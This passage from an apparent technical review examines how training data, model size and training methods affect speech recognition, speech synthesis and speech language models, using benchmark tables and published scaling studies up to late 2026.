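| English | 73,000 | 16.8% | 9.7% | 7.7% | −0.08 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 27.5% | 11.1% | 9.0% | −0.07 |
| Korean | 1,000 | 259.2% | 49.4% | 34.2% | −0.13 |
| Georgian | 90 | 130.9% | 106.3% | 45.1% | −0.30 |
| Greek | 24 | 116.6% | 89.1% | 64.9% | −0.11 |
| Swahili | 13 | 50.1% | 22.5% | 17.6% | −0.08 |

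Increasing model size from 250 million to one billion parameters helped much more than later increases. English transcription errors fell 42% over those two doublings and only another 21% over the next four. Georgian transcription, however, kept improving quickly because even the billion-parameter model could barely transcribe the language. Among the 50 languages with the least audio, all with under 35 hours, the average error rate fell from 59% at one billion parameters to 45% at nine billion.

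The amount of training audio alone is a poor guide to accuracy. The billion-parameter model did almost as well in Spanish with 2,000 hours as in English with 73,000, probably because Spanish spelling follows pronunciation more closely. It made far fewer errors in Swahili with 13 hours than in Greek with 24.

Larger models improved most at choosing the right spelling. Chen and colleagues found that the error rate on Taiwanese Mandarin fell from 31.0% at one billion parameters to 18.7% at 18 billion. When they ignored differences between characters with the same sound, small models already did well in Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin, and size added little. Large models also made better use of examples. Three transcribed clips of Quechua, a language absent from the training data, lowered the nine-billion-parameter model's character error rate from 38.3% to 27.4%.

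The results for hours of data were less regular. Most languages improved between 11,250 and 180,000 hours, but some got worse. Cantonese did, probably because the added Mandarin interfered. Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving at about 22,500 hours and then improved sharply when the team added 180,000 hours from YouTube. Chen, Tian and colleagues concluded that more data without more variety soon stops helping. In their conference slides, they called the evidence on data "less conclusive" than the evidence on model size.

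Variety probably explains more of the jump in Dutch than in Korean. The YouTube audio raised the Korean total from 1,000 to nearly 12,000 hours, so the added quantity alone may account for much of the jump there. The Dutch total less than doubled, from 1,700 to about 2,900 hours, and earlier doublings had brought no improvement, so the new kind of audio is the more likely cause.

The YouTube audio improved the largest model much less on other tests. When the team retrained the 18-billion-parameter model on 360,000 hours, its error rate stayed at 2.0% on clean LibriSpeech and 4.8% on a test of read Mandarin, although the Mandarin training set had grown by only 176 hours. On conversational Korean, the error rate fell from 15.2% to 15.0%, even though the Korean training audio had grown nearly twelvefold. The Korean test comes from a collection that had already supplied almost all of the original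 Korean training hours, so the model could learn little about this kind of speech from YouTube, whereas the read sentences in FLEURS resembled the original hours less.

For translation, model size mattered more than hours of training data. Increasing the model from one billion to nine billion parameters raised the English-to-German BLEU score from 16.6 to 28.9. The smallest model scored below 5, which is unusable, on 9 of 15 translations out of English. But larger models could not make up for missing examples. The score for Japanese to English, which had about one hour of training data, barely rose with model size. Adding training data to the billion-parameter model improved most language pairs but made English to German markedly worse. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model was too small for the extra data.

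### Recognisers built on text models

When a recogniser joins an audio encoder to a large language model, how much extra audio helps depends on which parts are trained on it. Mu and colleagues used a small network to connect Whisper's encoder to Qwen2.5, a seven-billion-parameter text model, and trained on 2,000 to 10,000 hours of transcribed Chinese. When they also trained the text model, they adjusted only a small set of extra weights. The table gives the character error rate averaged over two tests, one of meetings and one of online audio.

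| Training method | 2,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 10,000 hours | Errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder unchanged | 13.85% | 12.12% | 11.31% | 8% |
| Encoder trained last, with the other parts | 15.78% | 12.08% | 10.43% | 16% |
| Encoder trained first, on all 10,000 hours | 9.32% | 8.63% | 8.23% | 5% |
| The same, with a larger encoder | 8.21% | 7.82% | 7.36% | 5% |

Training all the parts together at the end gained the most from more data, mainly because it did so badly with little data. With 2,000 hours it did worse than leaving the encoder unchanged, and with 10,000 hours it did better. A developer who compared the two methods only at 2,000 hours would have chosen the one that did worse at 10,000.

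Training the encoder first gave the best results at every amount of audio, though adding audio then helped less because the encoder was already trained. With the larger encoder, trained on about 13,900 hours, the system needed only 2,000 hours for the remaining steps to match its result with the smaller encoder and 10,000 hours.

Mu and colleagues fitted a power law relating the error rate of their best method to total computing, with an exponent of −0.18. By this fit, halving the error rate takes about 47 times as much computing. Tencent's Hy ASR 3.0, which trained on tens of millions of hours, has about half the error rate of their method, with 4.16% against 9.45% on the meetings test and 3.74% against 7.00% on the online test. But Tencent's system also has a different encoder, text model and training procedure, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra hours alone.

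In languages with less audio, doublings can still remove more errors, as the Monsoon tuning runs on Indian speech showed in 2026.

### Recognition accuracy in late 2026

The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* compares seven recognisers from four Chinese companies on public tests. The table shows the best of them alongside Whisper large-v2, a 2022 model trained on 680,000 hours of audio. The last column gives the best result from any company other than the leader.

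| English test | Whisper large-v2 | Best in late 2026 | Best from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 5.2% | 2.25% | 2.31% |
| TED talks | 4.0% | 2.44% | 2.48% |
| FLEURS | 4.4% | 2.53% | 2.55% |
| Common Voice | 9.0% | 5.48% | 6.31% |
| European Parliament | 7.3% | 5.84% | 5.99% |

Error rates fell by 57% on LibriSpeech, by about 40% on TED talks, FLEURS and Common Voice, and by 20% on European Parliament speeches. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different teams with different rules for standardising text. The small improvement on the European Parliament speeches is consistent with mistakes in the reference transcripts, which probably keep the measured error rate from falling below about 3%. Part of the gain on all six tests may come from contamination or tuning, although Tencent checked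 for copies.

On most of these tests the leaders are too close to rank. The clean part of LibriSpeech has about 52,600 words, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points is about ten words, and the test can no longer separate the best systems on clear read speech. Averaged over all the English tests, Hy ASR 3.0 has an error rate of 5.22% and StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR Max has 5.38%. On Mandarin, the two best companies have error rates of 4.64% and 4.77%. The order also changes from test to test. For example, StepFun leads on LibriSpeech, and Alibaba's FunASR Flash leads on one of the Mandarin meeting tests.

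Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, published on December 1, 2026, compares a different group of systems on FLEURS, averaged over 45 languages. The larger of Mistral's two new recognisers matched Microsoft's Transcribe 2 and beat OpenAI's GPT Transcribe, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Scribe v2 and Whisper large-v3. The smaller, built on a three-billion-parameter text model, came third. FLEURS has only about three hours of test audio per language, so small differences in a single language are weak evidence that one system is better.

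Mistral also found that starting from a larger text model improved the transcription of names of medicines, places and famous people. Such names are rare in speech, and a text corpus contains far more of them than any audio corpus. A developer who wants to transcribe names more accurately may therefore gain more from a better text model than from several million more hours of audio.

### Where recognisers still fail

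Distance from the microphone remains one of the largest problems. Distant microphones pick up echo and several voices at once. In Tencent's comparison of seven systems on Mandarin meetings, character error rates were 5.5% to 7.9% when each speaker wore a microphone and 21% to 34% when the microphone was across the room. The final version of Hy ASR 3.0 did slightly worse on the distant recordings than its preview version, at 21.5% against 21.3%, even though its later training stage included more speech from difficult acoustic conditions. Older English results show the same gap, with Whisper large-v2 having a word error rate of 16.9% on meetings recorded with close microphones and 36.4% with a distant one.

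Accents still roughly double the error rate. On European Parliament speeches in English, the seven systems had error rates of 5.8% to 9.5% on the ordinary test and 11.8% to 21.0% on the accented one. Hy ASR 3.0 had the lowest rate on the ordinary test but ranked fifth on the accented one, where it had also become slightly worse since its preview. The systems differ widely on the accented test, so it clearly still separates better systems from worse ones.

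Accuracy also varies widely across systems when the speech is quiet or the room is noisy. On Tencent's own recordings of this kind, error rates ranged from 7.5% to 43.0%. StepAudio 3 ASR Max had the highest rate, although it had the best result on clean LibriSpeech.

Dialects are hard to test because many have no standard spelling and the same sentence can have several correct transcripts. Tencent therefore asked people to judge transcripts in 13 groups of Chinese dialects. They rated 64.7% of Hy ASR 3.0's transcripts entirely correct, compared with 61.9% for FunASR Flash and 52.2% for ByteDance's Doubao. Results differed more within single groups, with Hy ASR 3.0 reaching 83.3% in Cantonese and 70.3% in Southern Min, and FunASR Flash doing better in Wu. When the judges accepted different wording with the same meaning, FunASR Flash was one point ahead overall, so some of what counts as an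 error in dialect is a disagreement about how to write it down.

Tencent's largest reported recent improvement was also in dialects. Its error rate on a public collection of regional Mandarin fell from 5.17% in the preview to 3.77% in the final version. Extra dialect speech in the later training stage probably contributed, although other parts of training may have changed too.

Error rates are much higher in small languages. The largest OWLS model still got 65% of the words wrong in Greek and 71% in Amharic. Current commercial systems should do much better, because the OWLS models had very little audio in such languages and did not use a large text model. But the results show the limits of making a model larger without adding data. In Afrikaans, with under six hours of audio, the error rate was 87% for the smallest model and 92% for the largest.

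Words that sound alike remain difficult even in Mandarin. Tencent tested keywords that a listener can identify only from the rest of the sentence. Hy ASR 3.0 got 61.9% of them right, and the best system from another company got 54.6%. A model cannot learn which word the speaker meant from more recordings of the same sounds, so progress depends on how well it understands the sentence.

### Synthesis experiments that vary the hours

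In 2024, Amazon's BASE TTS project increased model size and training audio together, up to about a billion parameters and 100,000 hours. Versions with at least 10,000 hours and 500 million parameters began to read complicated sentences with natural intonation. Because size and audio grew together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The Llasa speech synthesis project varied them separately in 2025, first training a billion-parameter model on 80,000, 160,000 and 250,000 hours, then training larger models on the largest set. Speech became more natural both with more audio and with larger models.

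The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Inworld, describes a test of pretraining on about a million hours of raw speech without transcripts. Inworld trained a text model to continue this speech, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 hours of speech with transcripts. It also fine-tuned a copy of the text model on the same transcribed speech without the speech pretraining. The pretrained version had a word error rate about 15% lower and a speaker similarity about 3% higher.

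Those gains are modest for ten times as much audio, especially since a 15% cut from an error rate of 2% is only 0.3 percentage points. Inworld ran this test only on its smaller model. In a separate comparison of pretrained models, the eight-billion-parameter model continued a speaker's voice more faithfully than the one-billion-parameter model, so a larger model might have gained more from the same million hours.

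None of these experiments reaches the millions of hours of audio that developers use in 2026. The only evidence at that scale comes from comparing systems that also differ in design, and the results depend on whether a developer measures intelligibility, similarity to the target voice or expressiveness.

### Intelligibility

Intelligibility has levelled off on Seed-TTS-eval, the common voice-cloning test. Evaluators measure it by running a recogniser over the synthetic speech and counting mismatches with the text. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* gathers published results for more than 20 systems, and most of the recent ones have error rates of 1.5% to 2.5% in English and 0.8% to 1.5% in Chinese. When the OpenMOSS team listened to the mismatches that remained at error rates below about 2%, it found that most were recogniser errors on correctly spoken words.

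The test cannot measure further improvement in that range, which explains why extra hours seem to have no effect there. Its own model, trained on millions of hours, scored 1.8% to 1.9% in English, behind some systems with far fewer parameters. Kim and colleagues' synthesisers trained on half of their data scored about the same as the one trained on all of it. Published scores for the same system can also differ by more than the scores of rival systems do. Fish Audio lists Qwen3-TTS at 1.24% in English, while the OpenMOSS team gives 1.50% for the larger version of Qwen3-TTS.

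The systems still differ on harder sentences. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* compares S2, pretrained on more than 10 million raw hours of audio, with its predecessor S1. Both had an error rate of 0.54% on the ordinary Chinese sentences, but on a set of difficult Chinese sentences the rate fell from 17.0% with S1 to 6.0% with S2. Alibaba's CosyVoice 3, which used about a million hours, scored 5.8% on the difficult set, so ten times the raw audio did not guarantee a better result.

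Results in several languages suggest that the training method matters more than the last few million hours of audio. The table averages error rates over nine languages on a test that Alibaba designed for CosyVoice 3. "Reward training" means a later training stage that uses automatic scores, as Fish Audio's reinforcement learning does.

| System | Parameters | Without reward training | With reward training |
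|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.5 billion | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| MOSS-TTS | 8 billion | 6.5% | |
| MOSS-TTS, second design | 1.7 billion | 6.0% | |
| Fish Audio S2 | 4 billion | | 3.0% |

Tripling the size of CosyVoice 3 removed 12% of its errors, while reward training removed 45% of the smaller model's errors. After reward training, the two sizes were practically equal. MOSS-TTS, trained on millions of hours, did only slightly better than CosyVoice 3 did before reward training. The errors that reward training removed cannot have come from a lack of audio, because the hours of pretraining stayed the same.

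Languages with little audio are an exception. Fish Audio tested S2 in 24 languages, and it had the lowest error rate in 11 of them. Rivals did better mainly in languages for which Fish Audio had less than about 1,000 hours. In Romanian, S2 had an error rate of 10.7%, compared with 1.3% for ElevenLabs, and in Hindi the rates were 14.6% and 5.8%. S1 was unusable in Thai, with an error rate of 97%, which fell to 4% with S2. In Cantonese, S2, MiniMax and ElevenLabs all had error rates between 31% and 52%. Three unrelated systems are unlikely to all do so badly, so the cause may be the speech recogniser used to score the test.

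### Likeness of the voice

Speaker similarity compares a numerical profile of the synthetic voice with one of the sample, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even different real recordings of the same person score below 1, so the highest achievable score is uncertain. Systems still differ clearly, with English scores from 0.46 to 0.76 in the results collected by the OpenMOSS team. A system with a low error rate can still have low similarity. FishAudio-S1-mini has an error rate of 1.94% and a similarity of only 0.55, while the older Seed-TTS has an error rate of 2.25% and a similarity of 0.76.

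The limit on voice similarity seems to come from the model's design. The OpenMOSS team trained two designs on the same corpus. The larger model, with eight billion parameters, predicts the codes for each moment of sound with a single network. The smaller, with 1.7 billion, adds a second small network that predicts the codes one after another. The smaller model copied voices better, scoring 0.73 for similarity in English against the larger model's 0.71, and 0.80 in Chinese against 0.77. Without any extra training audio, both models also did better when they continued the voice sample as if it were their own speech than when they received it as a separate reference.

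More data may help a system match a speaker's voice in languages where it was weak. Between Fish Audio's S1 and S2, similarity to the voice sample rose only from 0.785 to 0.797 in English, but from 0.69 to 0.79 in Thai. Over several minutes of English, average similarity rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so the voice drifted less. S2 also changed in other ways, including reward training that scored similarity directly, so the gains may not all come from data.

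### Expressiveness

Expressiveness has improved most in recent systems, and word error rates cannot measure it. EmergentTTS-Eval tests emotions, questions, foreign words, complicated sentences and sounds such as laughter. Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.5 Pro compares two spoken versions of each sentence and picks the better. Fish Audio S1 won 37% of its comparisons with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts and Fish Audio S2 won 82%, but the word error rate on these sentences was higher for S2 (8.2%) than for S1 (7.6%). For laughter and similar sounds, S2 won 92% of comparisons, but its word error rate was 25% because speech recognisers cannot reliably transcribe a sob or a giggle.

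The jump from S1 to S2 overstates how much S2 learned from its audio. Fish Audio had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the test sentences with instructions on how to deliver them before S2 read them, but it lists S1 without this help. The same kind of prompting raised gpt-4o-mini-tts's score against its own unprompted version from 50% to 62%. On another test, in which a model judges whether a voice is human, S1 scored 0.479, while S2 scored 0.483 without rewritten text and 0.515 with it.

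The extra audio probably helped S2 indirectly. S2's ability to follow instructions such as "whisper" depends on descriptions of delivery in its training text, and only a very large corpus contains enough examples of rare kinds of delivery to learn from. Fish Audio did not train a version on fewer hours, so the number needed is unknown. S2 also still had room to improve in expressiveness on this test. It won only 63% of comparisons on foreign words, and some OpenAI models did better in that category.

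## Returns in models that learn language from speech

A speech language model has a harder task than a recogniser or a synthesiser, because predicting what comes next requires vocabulary, grammar and some knowledge of the subject. Text models learn these from writing, so they can be used as a standard for judging how much speech a model needs to learn the same things.

Most of the evidence comes from tests that pair a right answer with a wrong one. The model passes an item if it assigns the higher probability to the right recording, so random guessing scores about 50%. The vocabulary test, sWuggy, pairs a real word such as "brick" with an invented one such as "blick". The grammar test, sBLIMP, pairs sentences such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". Two other tests use short stories with two possible endings. In Topic Cloze, the wrong ending comes from an unrelated story, so a model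 can reject it by topic alone. In Story Cloze, the wrong ending is plausible, and rejecting it takes some common sense. Researchers give text models the same tests in writing.

### The 2024 estimate: up to a thousand times slower

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on speech alone, with 20 million to 823 million parameters. The pretrained encoder HuBERT turned each second of audio into about 19 tokens, drawn from a set of 500. The corpus had 160,000 hours, including 53,000 of audiobooks, 24,000 from the European Parliament and 72,000 of synthetic stories. For each model size, they varied the training data from 2 to 100 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 82 billion tokens, or seven to eight passes over the corpus. They compared these models with Pythia, a public family of text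 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The loss of the speech models fell as a power of the computing spent, as it does for text, and test scores rose in step with the falling loss. Cuervo and Marxer could therefore fit accuracy Q directly to computing C:

Q ∝ C^γ

The last column of the table is calculated from their exponents. It shows how many times more computing a speech model needs to improve as much as a text model does with ten times more computing.

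| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Ratio | Speech equivalent of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 3.14 | 1,400 times |
| Topic Cloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 1.56 | 36 times |
| Story Cloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 2.7 | 500 times |

Ten times more computing multiplies a text model's grammar score by 10^0.066, a gain of 16%. A speech model needs 10^3.14 times more for the same gain, which is the source of the paper's often repeated "three orders of magnitude". The phrase describes a rate of improvement, though it is easy to misread as a fixed multiple. Doubling a text model's computing produces a gain that a speech model needs about nine times more computing to match, and the speech model falls further behind with each further doubling.

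The best speech model scored 61.3% on grammar, 78.0% on Topic Cloze and 56.7% on Story Cloze. The largest Pythia model scored 80.0%, 97.5% and 76.2% on the same tests. If the speech models' grammar scores kept following the same curve, reaching 80% would take about 300,000 times the computing used for the best model. That estimate uses an exponent of 0.021. An exponent of 0.025 would lower it to about 40,000 times, so the forecast is very sensitive to the fit.

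Cuervo and Marxer thought their extrapolations were probably too optimistic about speech, because their formula ignores how gains slow as a score nears its ceiling, and because the Pythia text models had trained for longer than was efficient, which makes text models look worse than they are. Apple's team argues in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* that Cuervo and Marxer may instead have overestimated the computing that speech requires, because they kept the same training settings at every budget, a practice known to scale poorly.

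Some of the gap may also come from the content of the recordings, not just the use of speech. At roughly 12,000 text tokens per hour, 160,000 hours of speech hold fewer than 2 billion text tokens, and nearly half of those come from simple synthetic stories. Pythia trained on about 150 times as much text, from far more varied sources.

### Why an hour of speech teaches so little language

Besides the shortage of words, another likely cause is the number of tokens per word. At 19 speech tokens a second, against about four text tokens, a speech model makes nearly five predictions for each one that a text model makes. Many of these are predictions of the next sound in a word that is already obvious, and they teach the model little about which word should follow. The ratio is higher in Apple's models, which use 80 frames a second, or 20 for every text token.

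Long sequences also limit how much speech a model can process at once. Cuervo and Marxer's models could process 2,050 tokens, which is less than two minutes of speech, or about a dozen sentences. A text model with the same limit would cover some 1,500 words, or ten minutes of talk. The plot of an audiobook develops over many pages, so a model that receives two minutes at a time rarely gets both a cause and its effect. Many of the other public datasets consist of even shorter fragments, cut for training speech recognisers.

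Finally, a speech model has to use some of its capacity on sound, which leaves less for meaning. The same sentence spoken by two people in two rooms can produce different tokens, and the model has to learn that they mean the same thing. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) tests sound and meaning separately, comparing models trained only on speech with models that also generate a stream of text. The speech-only models reproduced the frequencies of short sequences of speech sounds almost as well, but their continuations were far less fluent, as measured by how well a language model could predict the words. The gap was widest on prompts from web text, which has many names that rarely occur in speech.

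Cuervo and Marxer tried two remedies for the models' short context window. The first was to train on stories short enough to fit into it, using synthesised speech of Tiny Stories, a collection of simple machine-written tales. At every model size, models trained on these stories did better on both story tests than models trained on the same number of audiobook tokens. Because the tests used the same synthetic voice as the training stories, they repeated the comparison with other voices in the tests, and the advantage remained.

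The second remedy, merging common sequences of tokens into single longer ones, failed. It shortened the corpus from 10.9 billion tokens to 6.3 billion, and the loss kept falling with more computing at least as well as before. But test scores improved more slowly, and Story Cloze scores did not improve at all. Cuervo and Marxer had no explanation. *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025) attributes the failure to this way of merging tokens and proposes syllable-sized units instead.

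### The same recordings as sound and as text

*GSLM2*, from Meta, is the most direct test so far of the slower-scaling claim, because it compares speech and text models trained on the same content. Meta's team trained speech models on 600, 6,000, 60,000, 600,000 and 6 million hours of English conversation, and text models on machine transcripts of the same recordings. The models grew with the data, from 90 million to 6.5 billion parameters, so the results show the combined effect of more hours and more parameters.

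The team fitted a power law with no error floor, in which the error rate falls as N^(−γ), where N is the hours of audio. The error rate is averaged over the vocabulary, grammar and Topic Cloze tests. These exponents cannot be compared with Cuervo and Marxer's, which relate accuracy to compute. Only the gap between speech and text within each study is comparable.

| Model | γ | Errors removed by ten times more hours |
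|---|---|---|
| Text, from transcripts | 0.073 | 15% |
| GSLM2, six streams of units | 0.060 | 13% |
| The same encoder, one stream | 0.055 | 12% |
| Older encoder (SpidR), one stream | 0.040 | 9% |

With the older encoder, a speech model needs about 67 times more audio to match what a text model gains from ten times more transcripts, while GSLM2 needs about 16 times more. Speech models therefore still improve more slowly with added data than text models do, but much of the difference in 2024 came from how researchers converted sound into units.

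GSLM2 also starts further behind, and its slower improvement widens the gap. The team estimates that GSLM2 would need roughly 100 times as much audio to match the text model trained on transcripts of 6 million hours of audio, while the older design would need roughly 10,000 times as much. For GSLM2, that is about 600 million hours, more than users upload to YouTube in two years. The estimate extends a line through five points and does not allow for improvement levelling off, so the true figure could be much higher.

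GSLM2's improvement came from taking units from six layers of the encoder at once, whereas earlier systems used one. Each layer represents speech differently. In Meta's encoder, units from the shallower layers gave the best vocabulary and grammar scores, and units from the deeper layers gave the best Topic Cloze scores. To check that the variety mattered, the team also trained a model on six copies of the same layer, and it did no better than a model with a single copy. This supports the idea that a single stream of units forces a compromise between sound and meaning.

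Meta's results also suggest that more hours improve some abilities more than others. For GSLM2 the exponent was 0.116 on Topic Cloze and only 0.044 on vocabulary. A model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, scored 71.8% on grammar and 84.5% on Topic Cloze. The largest model, trained on conversation instead and with 100 times as many hours, scored 72.9% and 90.5%. The small gain in grammar may be partly due to the change of material, since audiobooks are closer than conversation to the carefully formed sentences of the test.

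On that grammar test, the 60,000-hour audiobook model slightly beat a text model trained on transcripts of the same books, which scored 71.5%. The text model did much better on a harder test, scoring 85.4% to GSLM2's 69.9%. This test checks agreement between words, as in "the strategists analyze", using words that range from common to rare. Training the largest version of GSLM2 also took about five times as much computing as training the text model it was compared with.

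Apple's experiments used more hours of audio and a different method. Its diffusion models learn to turn noise into a stretch of sound, without ever converting speech into discrete tokens. Such models do not readily give the probability of a sentence, so the team could not use the paired tests. It instead compared how often short sequences of speech sounds occur in generated and real speech. That measure improved predictably as computing increased, much as grammar and story scores do for token-based models.

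Apple's team then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of audio, with five minutes of context and added features from Whisper's encoder, which had learned from transcripts. The loss fell to 0.0047, below the 0.0055 that the scaling law for the smaller models had given as irreducible, so that limit applied to the earlier design rather than to speech in general. The model produced expressive conversations between several speakers in several languages, but they did not stay coherent for long. The team concluded that scaling speech-only models further is impractical with current budgets and data, unless someone finds a better representation or adds text.

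### Starting from a text model

By 2025, according to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization*, nearly every speech language model trained on millions of hours of audio either started from a text model or included text in its training. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) asked in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* whether Cuervo and Marxer's pessimistic forecast applies to such models.

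Their models start from the weights of a trained text model and continue training on data that interleaves text and speech. In the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the model might receive "the cat" as text, "sat on" as speech tokens and "the mat" as text. To predict across these joins, it has to connect the sound of words with what it learned about them from text. Software chose stretches averaging ten words to present as speech, until 30% of the words were speech. The team mixed this material in equal parts with plain speech and plain text. The audio came to 84,000 hours of real speech and 30,000 hours of synthetic stories, less than Cuervo and Marxer had used.

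The choice of starting text model mattered a great deal. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters gave better results than several models more than twice its size. Text ability did not predict the results either, since one of the models Qwen2.5 beat does better on ordinary text tests.

With this starting point, interleaved training beat training on speech alone in the story tests after about 5,000 steps, or 720 million tokens, and the lead grew with more training. Training on speech alone did better on grammar, perhaps because the interleaved model received less speech in each step. With a weak text model of 125 million parameters, interleaving did worse than speech alone at every training budget except the largest.

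For the scaling analysis, the team fixed five computing budgets and trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters within each, using fewer tokens for the larger models. At the two smallest budgets, the smallest model did best on the story test. At the largest budget, the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 4.2 billion tokens, did best by a wide margin. Under Cuervo and Marxer's formula, the same budget would have gone to a 463-million-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens. On this evidence, a developer with a good text model should train a much larger model on much less speech than the formula implies.

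The scores also rose faster with computing than those in Cuervo and Marxer's curves. However, Maimon and colleagues counted only the computing for the speech stage, because anybody can download the text models. A larger text model is a larger network that has also learned more language from trillions of words, and the computing for that learning is left out. The steeper curve thus reflects both faster learning from speech and a better starting point at each size. Maimon and colleagues also had few model sizes to choose from, and some scores were close to their ceiling.

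Their largest run used 15 billion tokens and scored 88.3% on Topic Cloze and 66.7% on Story Cloze, ahead of models trained on many times more data. Part of the lead on Story Cloze came from the voice, because the synthetic stories and the original test use the same speaker. With four other voices, the score fell to 60.3%. In an earlier, smaller experiment, a model trained only on synthetic stories scored 81% on Topic Cloze in the familiar voice and 72% in the others, while a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic speech scored about 82% in both. Cuervo and Marxer found that the benefit of the stories survives a change of voice, but these results are less reassuring and suggest that real recordings are needed at least for variety.

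The grammar score was 59.8%, below the 61.3% scored by Cuervo and Marxer's much smaller speech-only model. Text had given the model knowledge of how stories go, but had not made it better at choosing between "eat" and "eats".

### Making speech out of text

If text supplies most of the knowledge, a developer can also convert text into speech tokens and train on those. Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Speech-Text Pre-training with Synthetic Interleaved Data*, which contributed to GLM-4-Voice, a spoken assistant from Zhipu AI. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to convert text into speech tokens without generating audio first. They then took educational web pages in English and Chinese and replaced about 30% of the text on each page with these tokens.

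The method produced 600 billion tokens of interleaved data. If half of them were speech, at 12.5 tokens a second, that would be about 6.7 million hours of speech. One GPU generated 25,000 tokens a second, so generating that speech would take roughly 3,300 GPU-hours. Preparing as many hours of real recordings at the speeds of published pipelines would take 190,000 to 320,000 GPU-hours. The synthetic speech is less accurate than careful recordings. When the team converted samples to audio and transcribed them, the word error rate in English was 11.6%, mainly because web text contains things that are hard to pronounce.

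The team started from a text model with 9 billion parameters and varied only the amount of interleaved data. Every version also trained on 700,000 hours of real speech, on speech paired with transcripts and on text. In the question tests, the model hears a question and must answer it in speech.

| Interleaved tokens | Topic Cloze | Story Cloze | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 51.7% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
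| 100 billion | 80.9% | 59.4% | 37.0% | 11.7% |
| 200 billion | 82.1% | 61.5% | 44.0% | 18.7% |
| 600 billion | 82.9% | 62.4% | 50.7% | 26.5% |

Without interleaved data, the model could answer almost no questions aloud, although the text model it started from could answer many of them. Training on real speech and transcripts had not carried that ability over to speech. The story scores had nearly levelled off by 200 billion tokens, but the scores for factual questions were still rising at 600 billion. More synthetic data also meant longer training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training steps.

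On three tests of spoken questions, the finished model answered an average of 31% correctly and Moshi 13%, though Moshi had trained on ten times as much real speech (7 million hours).

Zeng and colleagues also found that shorter sequences helped, unlike Cuervo and Marxer. Accuracy rose as they lowered the rate from 50 tokens a second, but the gains levelled off at 12.5. They rejected 6.25 because the tokens then lost too much of the speech. Their tokeniser came from a speech recogniser, so its tokens keep the words and drop much of the rest. This may explain why fewer tokens helped here but merging HuBERT's tokens did not.

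*MOSS-Speech* borrowed the method to make 142,000 hours of synthetic speech, meant to offset the lack of facts in ordinary talk. These hours make up under 4% of the corpus, and the OpenMOSS team published no comparison with a model trained without them, so their contribution is unknown. The team expected most of the knowledge to come from the text model, and designed the training to protect that knowledge.

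Freezing the text model during the first stage helps protect it. Models trained this way scored 85.2% on Topic Cloze and 63.1% on Story Cloze, compared with 77.7% and 56.6% for models trained on the same recordings with all weights trainable from the start. This gain is almost as large as the one Zeng and colleagues got from their first 100 billion interleaved tokens, and it required no extra audio. The protection was only partial, since the score on MMLU, a written exam covering many subjects, still fell from 76.6% to 66.5%. Without the frozen first stage, it fell to 62.1%.

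### What the real speech adds

In models like these, a rising score on a language test is poor evidence that more recordings helped. A better test would change only the hours of real speech and keep the text model and the synthetic data the same. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of this test with a text model of 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the 700,000 hours of untranscribed speech contributed almost nothing to scores on three benchmarks. When they removed all of it, Topic Cloze went from 77.5% to 78.0%, Story Cloze from 55.4% to 55.9%, and Llama Questions from 18.3% to 17.7%.

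The result has limits because those hours made up only about 3% of the trillion training tokens, and a small model may be unable to learn everything in the mixture, as the team suspects. Real speech also influenced training indirectly, because the tokeniser and the model that turned text into speech tokens both learned from recordings.

*GSLM2* lists three versions of Moshi, all trained on 7 million hours of real speech, that differ in the text used for training.

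| Version of Moshi | Vocabulary | Grammar | Topic Cloze | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 74.8% | 59.9% | 80.9% | 56.9% |
| Speech only, starting from a text model | 74.3% | 58.9% | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| Speech and text, starting from a text model | 72.6% | 58.8% | 83.0% | 60.8% |

Text improved the story scores by a few points and slightly lowered the others, so 7 million hours of speech alone had been enough for the model to learn most of what these tests measure. The tests are easy compared with answering factual questions, where interleaved data raised scores from near zero. GSLM2, which uses no text, reached 90.5% on Topic Cloze with slightly fewer hours and a slightly smaller model than Moshi, so better units helped more here than text did.

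After further training on spoken dialogues, *MOSS-Speech* answered 45.2% of spoken TriviaQA questions correctly in text and 28.8% in speech. Because the same model gave both sets of answers, the 16-point gap cannot be due to ignorance of the facts. It shows how poorly the model uses its text knowledge when answering in speech. Better alignment between text and speech, from interleaved data or a change in training, could close the gap without new recordings.

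None of these tests measures features found only in recordings, such as intonation, hesitation, interruption and laughter. GSLM2's units are designed to leave out most of them. A synthesiser reading educational web pages also produces few of them, so a model trained mainly on synthetic speech is likely to talk like someone reading aloud. More hours of natural conversation probably help most with these features, and measuring the gain would require testing how a conversation sounds and flows as those hours increase.

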